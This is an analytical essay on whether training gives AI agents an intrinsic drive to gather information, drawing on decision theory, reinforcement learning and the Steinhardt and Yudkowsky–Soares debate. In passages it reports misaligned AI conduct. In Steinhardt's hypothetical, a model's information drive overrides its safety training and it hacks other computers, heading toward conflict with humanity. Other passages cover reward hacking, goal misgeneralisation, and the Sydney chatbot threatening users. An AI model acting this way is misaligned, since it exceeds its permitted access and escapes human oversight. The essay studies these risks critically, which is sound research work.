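# Whether capable agents acquire intrinsic drives to gather information

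## What it means to value information for its own sake

In economics, psychology and computer science, an agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, a rat or a chess program. Agents mostly gather information for some further purpose. A driver checks the traffic report to choose a road, and a doctor orders a blood test to choose a drug. But people also stay up late to learn the fate of characters in a novel, and they seem to want that knowledge for its own sake. Philosophers distinguish ends, or terminal goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, from means, or instrumental goals, which it wants for what they bring about. In *Natural curiosity*, Nagel (2023) defends an old view that curiosity is simply the desire for knowledge as an end.

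AI agents now gather information by searching the web, opening files, running tests and questioning their users. They may do this only as far as their tasks require, or training may give some of them a drive to find things out even when no task requires it.

It is hard to tell whether an agent values information for its own sake or as a means to something else, because the two motives usually produce the same behaviour. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) illustrates this kind of problem with Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant watches. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, and an assistant that guesses wrong will keep cooking her the wrong meals. Curiosity is just as hard to identify, since someone who reads the financial pages every morning may love the news or may own shares.

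Intrinsic and instrumental motives for gathering information can be distinguished only when the information has no use. Identifying such cases requires a measure of how useful information is, which decision theory has had since the 1960s.

### What a piece of information is worth

The value of information is the expected gain in a decision from learning something before deciding, by the agent's own goals and beliefs. "Expected" here means an average over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer worked with the idea in 1961 and Ronald Howard in 1966. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, who apply it to AI assistants, write it as follows. Let b stand for the agent's present beliefs and V(b) for the expected payoff of the best action on those beliefs. A question q has several possible answers y, each with probability p(y),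 and the answer y would move the agent's beliefs to b_y. Then

VoI(q) = Σ p(y) · V(b_y) − V(b)

where the sum runs over the answers. The sum is the expected payoff of asking first and then choosing. V(b) is the expected payoff of choosing now.

Suppose an agent must choose between a safe 5 points and a gamble on a fair coin that yields 10 or 0. If it knows nothing more, both options are worth 5. If it can see the coin before choosing, it takes the 10 when the coin shows a win and the safe 5 when it shows a loss. Each happens half the time, so the look is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 − 5 = 2.5, and the agent should give up at most 2.5 points for it. A less reliable look is worth less. If a tipster calls the coin correctly four times in five, the gamble is worth 8 after a favourable tip and 2 after an unfavourable one. The agent then gambles only after a favourable tip, so the tip is worth 0.5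 × 8 + 0.5 × 5 − 5 = 1.5.

If the safe payment rises to 7 points, a perfect look is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7 − 7 = 1.5 points. At 10 points, the look is worth nothing, because the gamble can at best tie with the safe option. With the original payments, a look is also worth nothing to an agent that already holds the gamble and cannot swap it, because the agent will get 10 or 0 regardless of what it learns. Information that cannot change any choice open to the agent is called non-instrumental. *To know or not to know?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) reviews the animal experiments on this kind of information. In most of them, the animal can learn early whether food is coming but can do nothing to make it come.

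In each of these cases, seeing the coin removes one bit of uncertainty, in the unit that Claude Shannon's theory of communication uses. So the amount of information in a message, which depends on how uncertain the agent was, is different from the value of that information, which depends on what the agent could do with it.

When payoffs are in money rather than points, an agent's attitude to risk complicates the calculation of what information is worth. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes the increase in expected utility (utility being a number for how good an outcome is to the agent) from the buying price, which is the most the agent should pay for the information. The two measures can rank pieces of information differently. But when one is zero, so is the other, and this is the most important case for telling whether an agent values information as a means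 or as an end.

### Free information, and why only a price is telling

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent which maximises expected utility never lowers its expected payoff by taking free information before it chooses. As Skyrms states the theorem in *The Value of Knowledge*, the expected payoff rises whenever there is some chance that the information will affect the decision. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces forerunners of Good's result to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

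The proof is that an agent that waits for the answer can pick the best action for each possible answer, while an agent that decides now must fix one action for all of them. The agent that waits could still pick that same action every time, so it cannot expect to do worse. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare this with taxation. A government that may give each state the tax regime that suits it best will raise at least as much total income as one that must impose a single regime on all of them, because it does at least as well in every state. The guarantee concerns only expectation, so information can still mislead the agent in a particular case.

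Good's theorem rests on several assumptions, some of them stronger than they look. The information must be free in every sense, including time and lost opportunities. Looking must not change the facts, as it does in a film comedy Skyrms recalls, where Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check. The agent must also expect to learn correctly from what it sees and then act sensibly, because someone who expects to read the evidence correctly and then choose the worst option has a good reason not to look.

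Ahmed and Salow raise a subtler worry about inexact observations. They imagine an unmarked clock face with a single hand that points in one of 60 directions, and an observer whose glance fixes the direction only to within one step on either side. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of those are even, so "even" looks twice as likely as "odd", although "odd" is true. At every other position, the glance also makes the wrong answer look twice as likely as the right one. Now suppose the observer can buy a bet on odd and a bet on even, each costing 60 cents and paying a dollar if it wins. The observer would buy neither without glancing, but always buys the losing bet after a glance. The example depends on the disputed view that one can receive evidence without knowing exactly what one has received, and Ahmed and Salow claim only that this view is not obviously wrong.

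The theorem also fails in evidential decision theory, which rates an act partly by what the act is evidence of. Skyrms describes an evidential agent that turns down free information because it foresees that it would then do something that is evidence of bad news.

These exceptions are narrow, and the theorem holds for most everyday choices. This makes an intrinsic drive to gather information hard to detect, because an agent without one would still collect all the useful information it could get for free. Collecting useless information is hardly better evidence of a drive, since an agent that values information only for its usefulness is indifferent between taking it and leaving it.

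An agent that values information for its own sake can be told apart from one that values it only for its use when information has a cost. Dong and colleagues have their agent subtract the cost of a question, c, from its value and ask only if the result is positive. This calculating agent therefore won't pay anything for information whose value is zero. Now consider an agent that also gets k points' worth of satisfaction from simply knowing. In the original gamble it will pay up to 2.5 + k to see the coin, but an observer who is unsure how the agent rates the odds will struggle to identify k. In the gamble without an exit, the calculating agent will pay nothing and this agent will pay up to k. Paying for information that has no use therefore shows that an agent values information intrinsically, and the most it will pay measures how much. People and several species of animal do pay for information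 they can't use.

Giving up reward for information shows that an agent values it for its own sake only if the agent itself expects the information to be useless. An experimenter can remove every use of a signal without the animal or program realizing it, and the agent is then giving up reward for a benefit it wrongly expects. Information that has no bearing on today's choices may also matter to later ones, so an agent that plans far ahead would give up something for that chance. A single such choice is therefore weak evidence of an intrinsic drive. An intrinsic drive for information is a stable tendency, across situations, to seek information as an end, even when this sets back the agent's other goals.

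### Calculation, drive, habit and feeling

An agent can investigate without an intrinsic drive to gather information, most simply by calculating whether an answer would improve its decision. Dong and colleagues built a system that does this when a user makes a vague request. A language model estimates how probable each possible meaning is, proposes a few questions with fixed sets of answers, simulates the replies, and calculates how much each question would improve its final choice. It asks the question with the highest value after subtracting the burden on the user, and acts when no question has a positive net value. They tested it on a guessing game that mixed animals, worth 1 point for a right answer, with medical diagnoses, worth 10. With a small penalty per question, it scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best version of a rival that asked questions until its confidence passed a fixed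 threshold. The same degree of doubt justifies more questions about a diagnosis than about an animal because a right diagnosis earns more points. The system's scoring gives no credit for knowledge itself, though an observer might well call it inquisitive about medicine.

A drive works differently, though it need not involve any thought about knowledge. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, whose view Nagel discusses at length, compares curiosity to fear. Fear makes an animal run, and running normally brings safety, but the animal need not have an idea of safety. Similarly, curiosity can make an animal approach, sniff and handle a strange object, and so learn about it, without having any idea of knowledge. An AI system could therefore have a drive to gather information without having an explicit goal of the form "acquire information".

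Carruthers also holds that no sharp line divides curiosity from instrumental inquiry. He thinks an agent assesses instrumental inquiries against its current goals, and curiosity against its long-standing interests and values. Nagel doubts this, and asks what long-standing interest could explain why a monkey works for hours at a mechanical puzzle with nothing inside. The doubt seems justified. If a vague enough background interest could explain any investigation, there would be no clear boundary between an intrinsic drive and long-term calculation, and no behaviour could count as evidence of the drive.

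Habit is the easiest cause to mistake for a drive. A habit is a learned routine that continues whether or not the agent still values its result. For example, a software agent might have been rewarded in training for reading a project's change log before every edit. If it values information only as a means to better edits, it will skip the log when nothing in it could change the edit. If it has a drive for information, it may read the log anyway, but it will lose interest if the log is always blank and may look elsewhere. If it has a habit, it will keep opening the log even if it is always blank.

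Psychologists have long used a test of roughly this form on rats and people. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, define an action as goal-directed if it responds to changes both in what it causes and in how much the agent values the result. A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants fails the test. Balleine and Dezfouli warn that failing is weak evidence of habit, because the animal may be confused or forgetful, or have trouble connecting what it believes with what it wants.

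Another problem is that devaluation, the step meant to make the reward worthless, can fail. In earlier experiments, volunteers learned to press keys for snacks, ate one of the snacks until they were sick of it, and then often kept pressing for it. Some researchers concluded that a single day of training had formed a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many volunteers still wanted the snack, perhaps to take home. They ran a version with 107 participants in which pressing the devalued key lost the participant money. Habit-like pressing dropped drastically, and what remained was associated with weak devaluation, including cases where participants had misunderstood the instructions. Testing an AI agent with "useless" information carries the same risk, because if the experimenter has overlooked a use for the information,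 an agent that seeks it for that use will appear to have an intrinsic drive.

Curiosity can also mean a feeling. In *People's naïve belief about curiosity and interest*, people describing curiosity in their own words called it an active feeling towards uncertainty, and described interest as more stable. Adults can report this feeling but animals cannot, as Ajuwon and colleagues point out. Language models have learned from a vast amount of human writing, so they can produce the words "I am curious" whether or not they feel anything. *Metacognition of curiosity* leaves feeling out and defines curiosity as a desire to seek non-instrumental information, while noting that definitions vary. An agent that feels nothing could have a drive in this behavioural sense.

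### The reward in training and the goal of the trained agent

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives an observation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, and training adjusts the policy to make actions that led to reward more likely. Since reward often arrives late, many algorithms also have the agent estimate the value of a situation, which is the total reward it can expect from there on. Opening a map earns no reward in itself, but it may lead to a situation with high value because the map helps the agent earn reward later. The difference between reward and value thus parallels the difference between an end and a means.

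Every such agent has to explore, or it will settle on the first thing that works. The simplest method is to take a random action some small percentage of the time, which involves no curiosity. Nagel gives AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, as an example of how capable an agent can become without curiosity. Its only rewards were +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and it became stronger than any human player. But chess is a favourable case, because the whole board is always visible and there is no hidden information to gather.

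Reinforcement learning also has a counterpart to habit. Model-free agents store a value for each action in each situation and revise it only through repeated experience, so an action that used to be rewarded persists for a while after the rewards stop. Model-based agents learn how their surroundings work and plan with that knowledge, so they can drop a pointless action without trying it again. Psychologists commonly link model-free learning with habit and model-based learning with goal-directed action, although Balleine and Dezfouli think the experiments behind this pairing are hard to interpret.

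Designers can also build curiosity into an agent. In work that Nagel describes, Deepak Pathak and colleagues did this in 2017 by giving their agent an extra reward whenever it wrongly predicted what would happen next. Rewards for novelty, surprise or learning are called intrinsic rewards, and training with them explains why an agent would seek surprise. It is an open question whether an agent could develop such a drive without being designed to, when trained only on a task reward, a signal for doing the assigned job well.

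An agent rewarded only for its task may still come to value information for its own sake. In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves" into an agent, and that what the agent ends up pursuing depends on which grooves form. On this account, even a flawless reward for the task would leave open what the trained agent wants. Turner was attacking an assumption related to the reward hypothesis, the claim that every goal can be treated as the maximisation of some reward signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists that hypothesis among the field's dogmas, and it underlies the view that an agent rewarded only for its task must want only the task.

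Experiments show that an agent can learn a goal other than the one its training was meant to teach. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent stays competent in new surroundings but pursues a proxy, a goal that happened to earn the same reward in training. An agent that learned in mazes where the way to the exit always ran past a map might have learned to reach exits or to reach maps, and no one could tell which from its training record. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an early study, the part of the agent that chose actions and the part that estimated value had learned different proxies. More varied training can reduce the problem, and a different training objective may also help. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that the failure can occur when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises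 the agent's worst expected shortfall from the best achievable result.

Marklund and colleagues study a related failure, in which the reward function is wrong because it rewards a means to the goal. In their example, an agent spends most of its time in a neutral state. From there it can move to an instrumental state, where it receives −1 per step, and then to a terminal state, which gives a large reward M and sends the agent back for another long wait. Suppose the designer mistakenly gives a reward of M/20 for each step in the instrumental state. If M is large and the wait is long enough, the agent will stay there permanently, because it receives more reward that way than from rare visits to the terminal state. Under the true reward, it then scores −1 at every step, the worst possible result. If the instrumental state represents research, the agent researches forever and never delivers. Marklund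 and colleagues show that this error can arise when a system infers the reward from human choices, because people often choose things for what they lead to. An information-gathering drive that arose under a correct task reward would be a different and more surprising finding.

Language-model agents start from a neural network that learns to predict text from a very large body of human writing. The network is then trained further, often with reinforcement learning, to follow instructions and complete tasks. Developers turn this model into an agent by connecting it to tools and running it in a loop. The model writes a command, such as a web search, and software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes its next step, and the loop repeats until it gives a final answer. Looking something up is one of several actions the agent can take, and it takes time and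 money. A tendency to do it too much could come from the human writing, the reward in later training, or the instructions for the current task. An agent that over-researches because its instructions tell it to be thorough is following instructions rather than valuing information for its own sake.

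## The case that training will produce a drive for information

Neural networks learn most of their abilities and tendencies from data, without anyone choosing them, whereas engineers write ordinary software piece by piece. In *Intrinsic drives and extrinsic misuse*, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt (2023) argues that some of these tendencies will be drives, which he defines as coherent patterns of behaviour that push a system or its surroundings towards some outcome. A drive is unwanted if nobody built it in and it leads to consequences nobody wants. A chatbot that invents a fact shows only an unwanted behaviour, but one that keeps insisting on the fact and tries to convince a doubtful user has an unwanted drive.

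Steinhardt's notion of a drive is broader than an intrinsic drive for information. He prefers the word "drive" to "goal" because behaviour can do a lot of damage without aiming at anything. A persistent habit of running searches could therefore count as a drive in his sense, even if the agent would never give up anything it valued for the results.

Steinhardt describes two ways for unwanted drives to arise. One is reward hacking, in which a system scores well in ways its designers did not intend. In one of his examples, a network that was supposed to improve highway traffic blocked the on-ramps, which made the highway fast but overall traffic worse. An agent graded on how many sources it cites might likewise learn to collect sources it doesn't need. The other way can occur even when the reward has no flaw. A hard task requires many smaller skills, and these can carry over to situations where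 they don't help. For example, cats evolved to hunt because hunting kept them alive, but well-fed house cats still hunt birds and mice.

Steinhardt applied the idea to information in a companion scenario about a much more capable future model. Its developers train it to make queries that help it solve its tasks and, for safety, to do so only when a request calls for it. The model ends up with a general drive to acquire information, which the right request can activate. A user then asks it for everything it can find in physics. At first it stops after five or ten facts, but the user gets it to continue in a loop and leaves it running for several weeks. Its input is then a long series of queries, and the model continues the pattern until the drive outweighs its safety training. It breaks into other computers to learn faster, and the scenario escalates into a struggle with humanity, whose outcome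 Steinhardt leaves open.

Steinhardt put the probability that something like this scenario is possible at between 3% and 20%, and found two of his three other scenarios more plausible.

### What the argument needs

The argument has three premises. The first is that training rewards information-gathering across many tasks. The second is that a general tendency to gather information is easier to learn than calculating the value of information in each case. The third is that this tendency persists where gathering information is no longer useful.

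Few people would dispute that training often rewards finding things out. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, doubts that AI needs curiosity, but describes the conditions under which it would emerge. The agent's surroundings must be unpredictable enough to leave something to learn, but not so chaotic that learning is useless. The agent must also be able to turn what it learns into reward, remember it, and last long enough for the reward to outweigh the effort of learning it. A language-model agent that fixes a bug in an unfamiliar program seems to meet all these conditions within a single task. It can't see the whole program at the start, the fix depends on what it finds, and its findings stay in its input for the many steps that follow.

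The premise about ease of learning is more doubtful. Suppose an agent loses c points whenever it looks something up, and that looking brings a gain of v points on a share p of the training tasks and nothing on the rest. An agent that always looks earns pv − c per task on average, while an agent that can tell in advance which tasks need a look earns p(v − c). The second agent's advantage is c(1 − p), the penalty for a look multiplied by the share of tasks where looking is useless. If the penalty is 1 point and looking helps on 90% of tasks, the advantage is 0.1 points per task, so training only weakly rewards learning the difference. If looking helps on half the tasks, the advantage rises to 0.5 points. If working out whether to look loses the agent more points than this advantage, always looking is the better policy.

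So the premise is most plausible for training in which useless searches are rare or carry little penalty. Even then, instead of always searching or calculating whether each search is worthwhile, an agent could learn rough cues, such as searching when a question concerns recent events but not when it concerns arithmetic. Such cues may be nearly as easy to learn as a blanket tendency to search, and they would leave the agent with no general drive to gather information.

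Through goal misgeneralisation, a network can learn an easier goal instead of the intended one. *What goals will AIs have?* (2025) discusses a small network trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top right of the maze. When the experimenters put it elsewhere, the network went past it to the top-right corner. Going to the corner had earned the same reward in training as finding the cheese, and was apparently easier to learn. But the essay calls predicting which goals a network will find easier more an art than a science, and nobody can yet say whether gathering information would be easier to learn than the intended goal.

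The same essay applies this reasoning to goals that are useful almost everywhere. Learning important things helps with so many tasks that an agent might come to want knowledge as an end, which the essay calls a curiosity drive. The essay considers a hypothetical agent that has had vast amounts of reinforcement learning on varied tasks. Three people gave probabilities of 50%, 80% and 50% that proxies for reward, including these widely useful goals, would feature prominently in such an agent's motivation. These figures cover every proxy the agent might pick up, so the probability of a curiosity drive could be far lower. The essay notes that widely useful goals are a rather specific group among all possible proxies.

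### Why the tendency might persist

A drive should persist for at least a while after it stops being useful. Steinhardt's evidence for persistence, apart from the cats, comes mainly from Sydney, a chatbot that Microsoft released in early 2023. Sydney tried at length to convince a user that the year was still 2022, and threatened users to stop them revealing its "private" instructions. Steinhardt suggests that the first behavior came from a useful tendency to combat misinformation, and the second from an instruction to keep its rules secret. These explanations are guesses made after the fact, and neither case involves gathering information. But the cases do show that a language model can persist in behavior its developers did not intend, at least within one conversation.

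Steinhardt also gives a strong reason to expect drives to stay within limits. Thirst stops once an animal has drunk enough, but ambition may have no stopping point. In varied training, a drive without a stopping point would take over too much of the agent's behaviour and lower its reward, so the agent should learn to restrain it.

One of Steinhardt's exceptions is a drive to model the world. He thinks such a drive might raise reward so consistently that training never needs to restrain it. This is the most important step in the case for an information drive, but he gives it as an example without evidence. An agent can also improve its model of the world without making queries, by thinking harder about the information it already has, whereas each query takes time and often money. If training penalizes queries or limits their number, the exception may cover a drive to understand the world but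 not a drive to search for information.

Another of his exceptions seems more realistic for today's agents. Further training on a narrower set of tasks can remove limits that a model learned earlier, especially if the drive is consistently useful on the new tasks. For example, a developer might train a general model as a research assistant on questions so hard that one more search nearly always helps. The model would have few chances to learn when to stop searching. How far real agents search beyond what they need is an empirical question.

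The loop in the physics scenario adds a different kind of persistence, because the weeks of queries change only the text the model works from, not the model itself. A fresh copy with an empty record would be no more inclined to seek information than before. An intrinsic drive is a stable tendency across situations, so it would have to come from training. The loop could at most bring it out and strengthen it during one run. If a model searched obsessively only after thousands of its own searches, that would suggest it was copying its earlier behavior more than acting on a standing desire for knowledge. Such copying could still do harm, since agents now work for long stretches on their own.

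### Whether an agent can become capable without curiosity

Another argument is that a curiosity drive helps an agent become capable in the first place. In a 2023 essay, *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Nate Soares argued that an AI could get the benefits of curiosity without being curious. One commenter agreed that a superintelligent planner could reason its way to curious behaviour, but objected that this leaves out how an AI becomes that capable ("how do you get there?"). The commenter argued that a curiosity drive is a very effective addition to an agent's rewards, because it lets the agent improve its skills and its model of the world through free play. The commenter therefore expected powerful minds to have such drives unless their designers made a considerable effort to leave them out.

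Steve Byrnes, who writes about the safety of AI that would learn in roughly the way a brain does, develops this argument further in *The technical alignment problem* (2022, revised 2026). He expects designers to reward agents for satisfying curiosity, even though this is not what the designers ultimately want, because agents that start from nothing will not learn well without such a reward. The standard example is the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player must get a long series of moves right before earning any points. An agent that moves at random almost never scores, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Rewarding it for reaching new places gives it something to learn from long before it scores.

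Byrnes limits this argument to the early part of training. An AI that already knows a lot and wants to invent a better solar cell could seek out surprises because it has learned that this helps. He thinks designers could then probably switch off the curiosity reward without making the AI less capable. They would have good reason to do so, because he worries about an AI that hesitates to rescue someone from a fire because it is curious how people behave when they burn. But if learned tendencies outlast the rewards that formed them, as Steinhardt's argument supposes, the AI might keep its drive to seek surprises after the reward is switched off.

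The argument is weaker for language models, because their initial training on human writing gives them a great deal of knowledge before they act. Byrnes himself attributes most of their ability to imitation and warns against extrapolating from them to the brain-like systems he has in mind. For language models, the answer to the commenter's question is that people did much of the exploring and wrote down what they found. Even where the argument holds, it explains a drive that designers put in on purpose and gives no reason to think that a task reward alone would produce one.

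### Continuing a pattern and inventing a new method

A reader of the physics scenario saw a tension between two of its steps. In the first, the model keeps gathering information because that continues the pattern of its past outputs. In the next, it finds new ways to gather information, such as taking over other computers. But if the model's behavior can be predicted by extending that pattern, we should expect more queries of the same kind rather than a new method. The reader allowed that the story could work if the old ways of searching led smoothly to the new ones, and asked what sort of system would behave like this.

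The best reply is that the pattern in a series of actions can be their aim as well as their form. A model that continues the record of a strong player's chess game produces new moves that serve the same purpose as the earlier ones. A long record of queries could similarly lead a model to act like someone who is trying to learn as much as possible. The loop would then supply only the aim, and the problem-solving ability that the model gained in training would supply the new methods.

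This reply shows that the scenario is coherent, but not that it is likely. Both an agent that repeats a routine and an agent that will use any means to learn more could produce the record of queries, but a long loop can be evidence for the routine. Suppose that the second kind of agent would try a new method at 1% of its steps. Its chance of going 500 steps without trying one is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, while an agent with a fixed routine would be certain to do so. The agent with the routine is therefore about 150 times as likely to produce 500 ordinary queries in a row, and this ratio grows with every further ordinary query.

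If an agent has no reason to try anything new while its queries are working, an agent following a routine and one bent on learning would leave the same record until their usual sources ran out. The first would then repeat its queries or stop, while the second would look for another way to get information. Training on hard tasks often rewards agents for changing their approach when they get stuck, so the second outcome is plausible. It is most believable if the model's methods escalate gradually, so that each new step looks like a continuation of the steps already in the record.

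Long experimental runs give some support to both the reader's objection and Steinhardt's fear. When researchers gave language-model agents a goal and then exposed them to competing pressures, every model they tested drifted from the goal to some degree. This drift was correlated with a growing susceptibility to pattern-matching as the text got longer. The best agent, built on a 2024 model, still kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. In other experiments, models that had to balance several objectives began competently but later fell into imitating their own outputs or maximising one quantity without limit. The self-imitation fits the reader's objection, while the unlimited maximising is closer to what Steinhardt fears, although an agent can keep increasing a quantity by repeating the same move.

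## The case that a capable agent will only calculate what information is worth

Both sides of the debate expect capable AI agents to gather information, because an agent that never investigated anything would fail at most hard tasks. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warn that very capable AI could destroy humanity, argue that an agent can estimate how much a piece of information would help with its other goals and investigate for that reason alone. They conclude that a capable agent need not enjoy discovery or want it for its own sake.

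In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Soares separates three things that people call curiosity: a kind of fun that people value for its own sake, a drive that evolution gave them, and a set of useful behaviours, such as noticing a surprise and studying it until it makes sense. He thinks a capable AI will need the behaviours, but that it doesn't follow that it will care about the fun. He makes the same point about survival. A robot can't fetch the coffee if a truck hits it, so a robot that wants only to fetch coffee will reject any plan that involves walking in front of trucks. It needs no fear of death to do so. (He also rejects, in passing, the hope that a curious AI would keep people around to study them.)

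This shows only that one inference fails, and Soares says he isn't ruling out that an AI will develop something vaguely like a human drive. He and Yudkowsky go further in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A trait is convergent if very different minds would all end up with it. They argue that investigating is convergent and that human-style curiosity is only one way of doing it.

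### Investigating without curiosity

The supplement begins with the opposing argument that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would add curiosity to itself if it had none. Knowledge sometimes turns out to be useful in ways nobody could foresee, which is probably why animals evolved curiosity, and a superintelligence without curiosity would miss such knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this argument assumes an agent must either delight in discovery or never investigate at all.

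A hard case for this view is a walker who digs up a discoloured patch of ground out of curiosity and finds treasure, since the walker had no reason to think the patch mattered and it may seem that no calculation would have recommended digging. People are very curious about a strange squawk from the bathroom, a little curious about a discoloured patch of ground, and not at all curious about waking up with a hand still attached to the wrist. Evolution tuned these reactions to what tended to be worth investigating. An AI could study past surprises that turned out to be worth investigating and form the general idea of information that proves useful for non-obvious reasons. It could then decide to investigate every squawk, but odd patches only when digging takes little effort, and adjust this policy as results came in.

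Suppose an agent has records of 1,000 odd patches of ground, and four of them hid something worth 500 points on average. Looking under the next one is worth about 4/1,000 × 500 = 2 points. The agent should dig if digging uses up 1 point and walk on if it uses up 5. It doesn't need any idea of what might be down there or any interest in finding out, although anyone who watched it dig would probably call it curious.

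An agent could decide how much to explore in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that investigates its surroundings and minor anomalies, and spends time on topics that seem unimportant, because experience has shown that this is useful in the long run. In one of their examples, a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake uses up a whole galaxy trying every plausible recipe, then uses the rest of the universe it can reach to make the best one over and over. So even a huge amount of exploration is weak evidence that an agent values discovery for its own sake.

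The two kinds of agent should differ in when they stop searching. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) gives the example of an AI that wants only to make paperclips. At first it puts a lot of resources into finding better methods, but as the returns diminish it searches less and produces more. If a method that is 1% faster would save 10 hours over the next 1,000 hours of production, it is worth up to 10 hours of searching. With only 100 hours of production left, it is worth up to one. People, by contrast, keep wanting some novelty even when it brings them nothing else. Yudkowsky argues that exploration evolved as a means to other ends, but people came to enjoy it for its own sake, much as they enjoy sex even when they use birth control.

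### Pawns, car doors and titanium cubes

Yudkowsky and Soares think an agent that already investigates by calculation would see no point in adding a feeling of curiosity to itself. A chess player can protect pawns without a separate drive to protect them, and will probably play better without one, since a good plan sometimes gives up a pawn. For an AI that investigates only as a means to other goals, being offered curiosity would be like a person being offered a pill that made them delighted whenever they opened a car door. People open car doors to get in and out of cars, and few would want the pill. It wouldn't make them better at buying groceries, and might make them worse at it if they spent time opening and closing the door for pleasure.

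Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI need not adopt curiosity just because the pleasure of it would make the AI happier. They give the example of an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. It may correctly predict that if it rewrote itself to pursue happiness, it would be glad of the change and never want to go back. But it judges the change by its current goals and predicts that there would be fewer cubes, so it declines.

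These examples support the claim that an agent with no taste for discovery has no reason to acquire one, but they tell us less about an agent that already has it. Yudkowsky and Soares think even an AI that starts out with a curiosity drive might well replace it with calculation, because useless puzzles take time away from everything else it wants. The titanium-cube argument seems to count against this. An AI that wants discovery for its own sake would predict that it would make fewer discoveries without that desire, so it would refuse to remove it for the same reason that the cube-maker refuses happiness.

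The supplement suggests a way to resolve this, since it distinguishes a drive from the mental machinery that endorses it. Suppose an urge to investigate reduces an AI's useful work by 10 points a day and leads to 15 useless discoveries. If the AI counts only the work when it considers rewriting itself, it gains 10 points by removing the urge, which makes it like someone who wishes they could stop checking the news. If it also counts each discovery as a point, removing the urge would lose it 5 points overall, so it keeps the urge.

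So the replacement argument works for an urge that the agent doesn't endorse, but not for an agent that values information as an end. Such an agent might still replace a clumsy urge with careful planning, but it would be planning how to discover more. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this in a footnote, where they expect pressure towards efficient investigation only in AIs that don't otherwise prefer to investigate in an emotional way.

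### What the argument concedes

Yudkowsky and Soares are most confident that AIs won't specifically care about human-style curiosity, which they consider quaint and inefficient. They think a superintelligence would most likely decide what information is worth purely by calculation, though this isn't guaranteed. They also allow that language models may get some instrumental strategies mixed into their final values, as humans did. An AI rewarded early in training for exploring at random might develop its own instincts and desires about information, though these very likely wouldn't look exactly like human curiosity.

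This concession gives Steinhardt much of what he needs for his argument about today's agents. An AI that ran searches or collected files for their own sake, even at the expense of its other goals, would have an intrinsic drive for information whether or not it felt anything like wonder. Yudkowsky and Soares rule out such a drive only in their claim about superintelligence, of which they are less sure.

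John David Pressman's essay *Varieties of Doom* (2025) gives reasons to expect AI to be more humanlike in this respect. A model that predicts the next piece of text can get stuck in a loop, because each repetition makes another more likely. Pressman therefore expects working agents to have some mechanism for breaking out of loops, and suggests that human boredom can almost be seen as the same mechanism operating over several timescales. He also expects agents to keep choosing new things to learn, as some successful agents already do, such as Voyager, which plays the video game *Minecraft*. He gives each of these two features a probability of about 90%.

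Even if Pressman is right about both features, neither has to make an agent value novelty for its own sake. For example, a program that interrupts a model after its third identical sentence doesn't value variety. One reader of *Varieties of Doom* made the related point that different mechanisms may produce similar behaviour in future AIs without the same by-products. The pleasure people take in useless facts could be one such by-product.

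### Why animals need curiosity more than machines do

Gwern reaches a similar conclusion from biology. Curiosity is useful to an organism under certain conditions, such as when it can use what it learns and lives long enough for the benefit to outweigh the effort. These conditions would explain why plants are never curious and why the young are more curious than the old. In *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, Gwern argues that artificial agents can avoid several of the constraints that make curiosity worthwhile for animals.

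One limit on animals is that they can't copy their brains. A kitten has to learn to pounce by playing because it can't be given an adult cat's trained brain. Engineers could copy a trained robot cat's network into every new body, and the network would need only seconds or minutes to adjust to each body's quirks. Robots could also share their raw experience, whereas people can share only the small part they can put into words.

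Sharing information changes who needs to explore. Suppose discovering a fact uses up 100 points, and each agent that knows it gains 1 point. An animal on its own should not look for it. A fleet of 1,000 agents that share what they learn should send one to find it, for a net gain of 900 points. The other 999 don't have to explore, and the one that does could be following an assignment.

Gwern adds that the best way for a fleet to explore may be for its agents not to act curious at all. In posterior sampling, each agent is given its own hypothesis about the world, with likelier hypotheses assigned more often, and acts as though that hypothesis were certainly true. The fleet's shared model then learns from the agents' successes and failures. The fleet explores very well this way, even though no agent doubts its own hypothesis. AI can also learn from the vast record of human trial and error,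 including many thousands of years' worth of video, some of which shows people attempting reckless stunts.

But sharing information across a fleet works best for facts that are the same for everyone. A language-model agent often needs to know where the bug is in one company's program, or what one user meant by a vague request. The rest of the fleet can't tell it these things, so it still has to investigate within each task. Gwern argues that agents trained in many varied simulations can learn to explore each new situation in the best possible way. Such an agent would put no intrinsic value on information and would ignore useless information, though its exploration might look like curiosity to a naive observer.

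That describes an ideal result of training, and real training may fall short of it. Gwern's conditions also concern when investigation is useful, not whether an agent that investigates will treat information as a means or as an end. Human curiosity presumably evolved because it was useful, yet people came to value discovery for its own sake.

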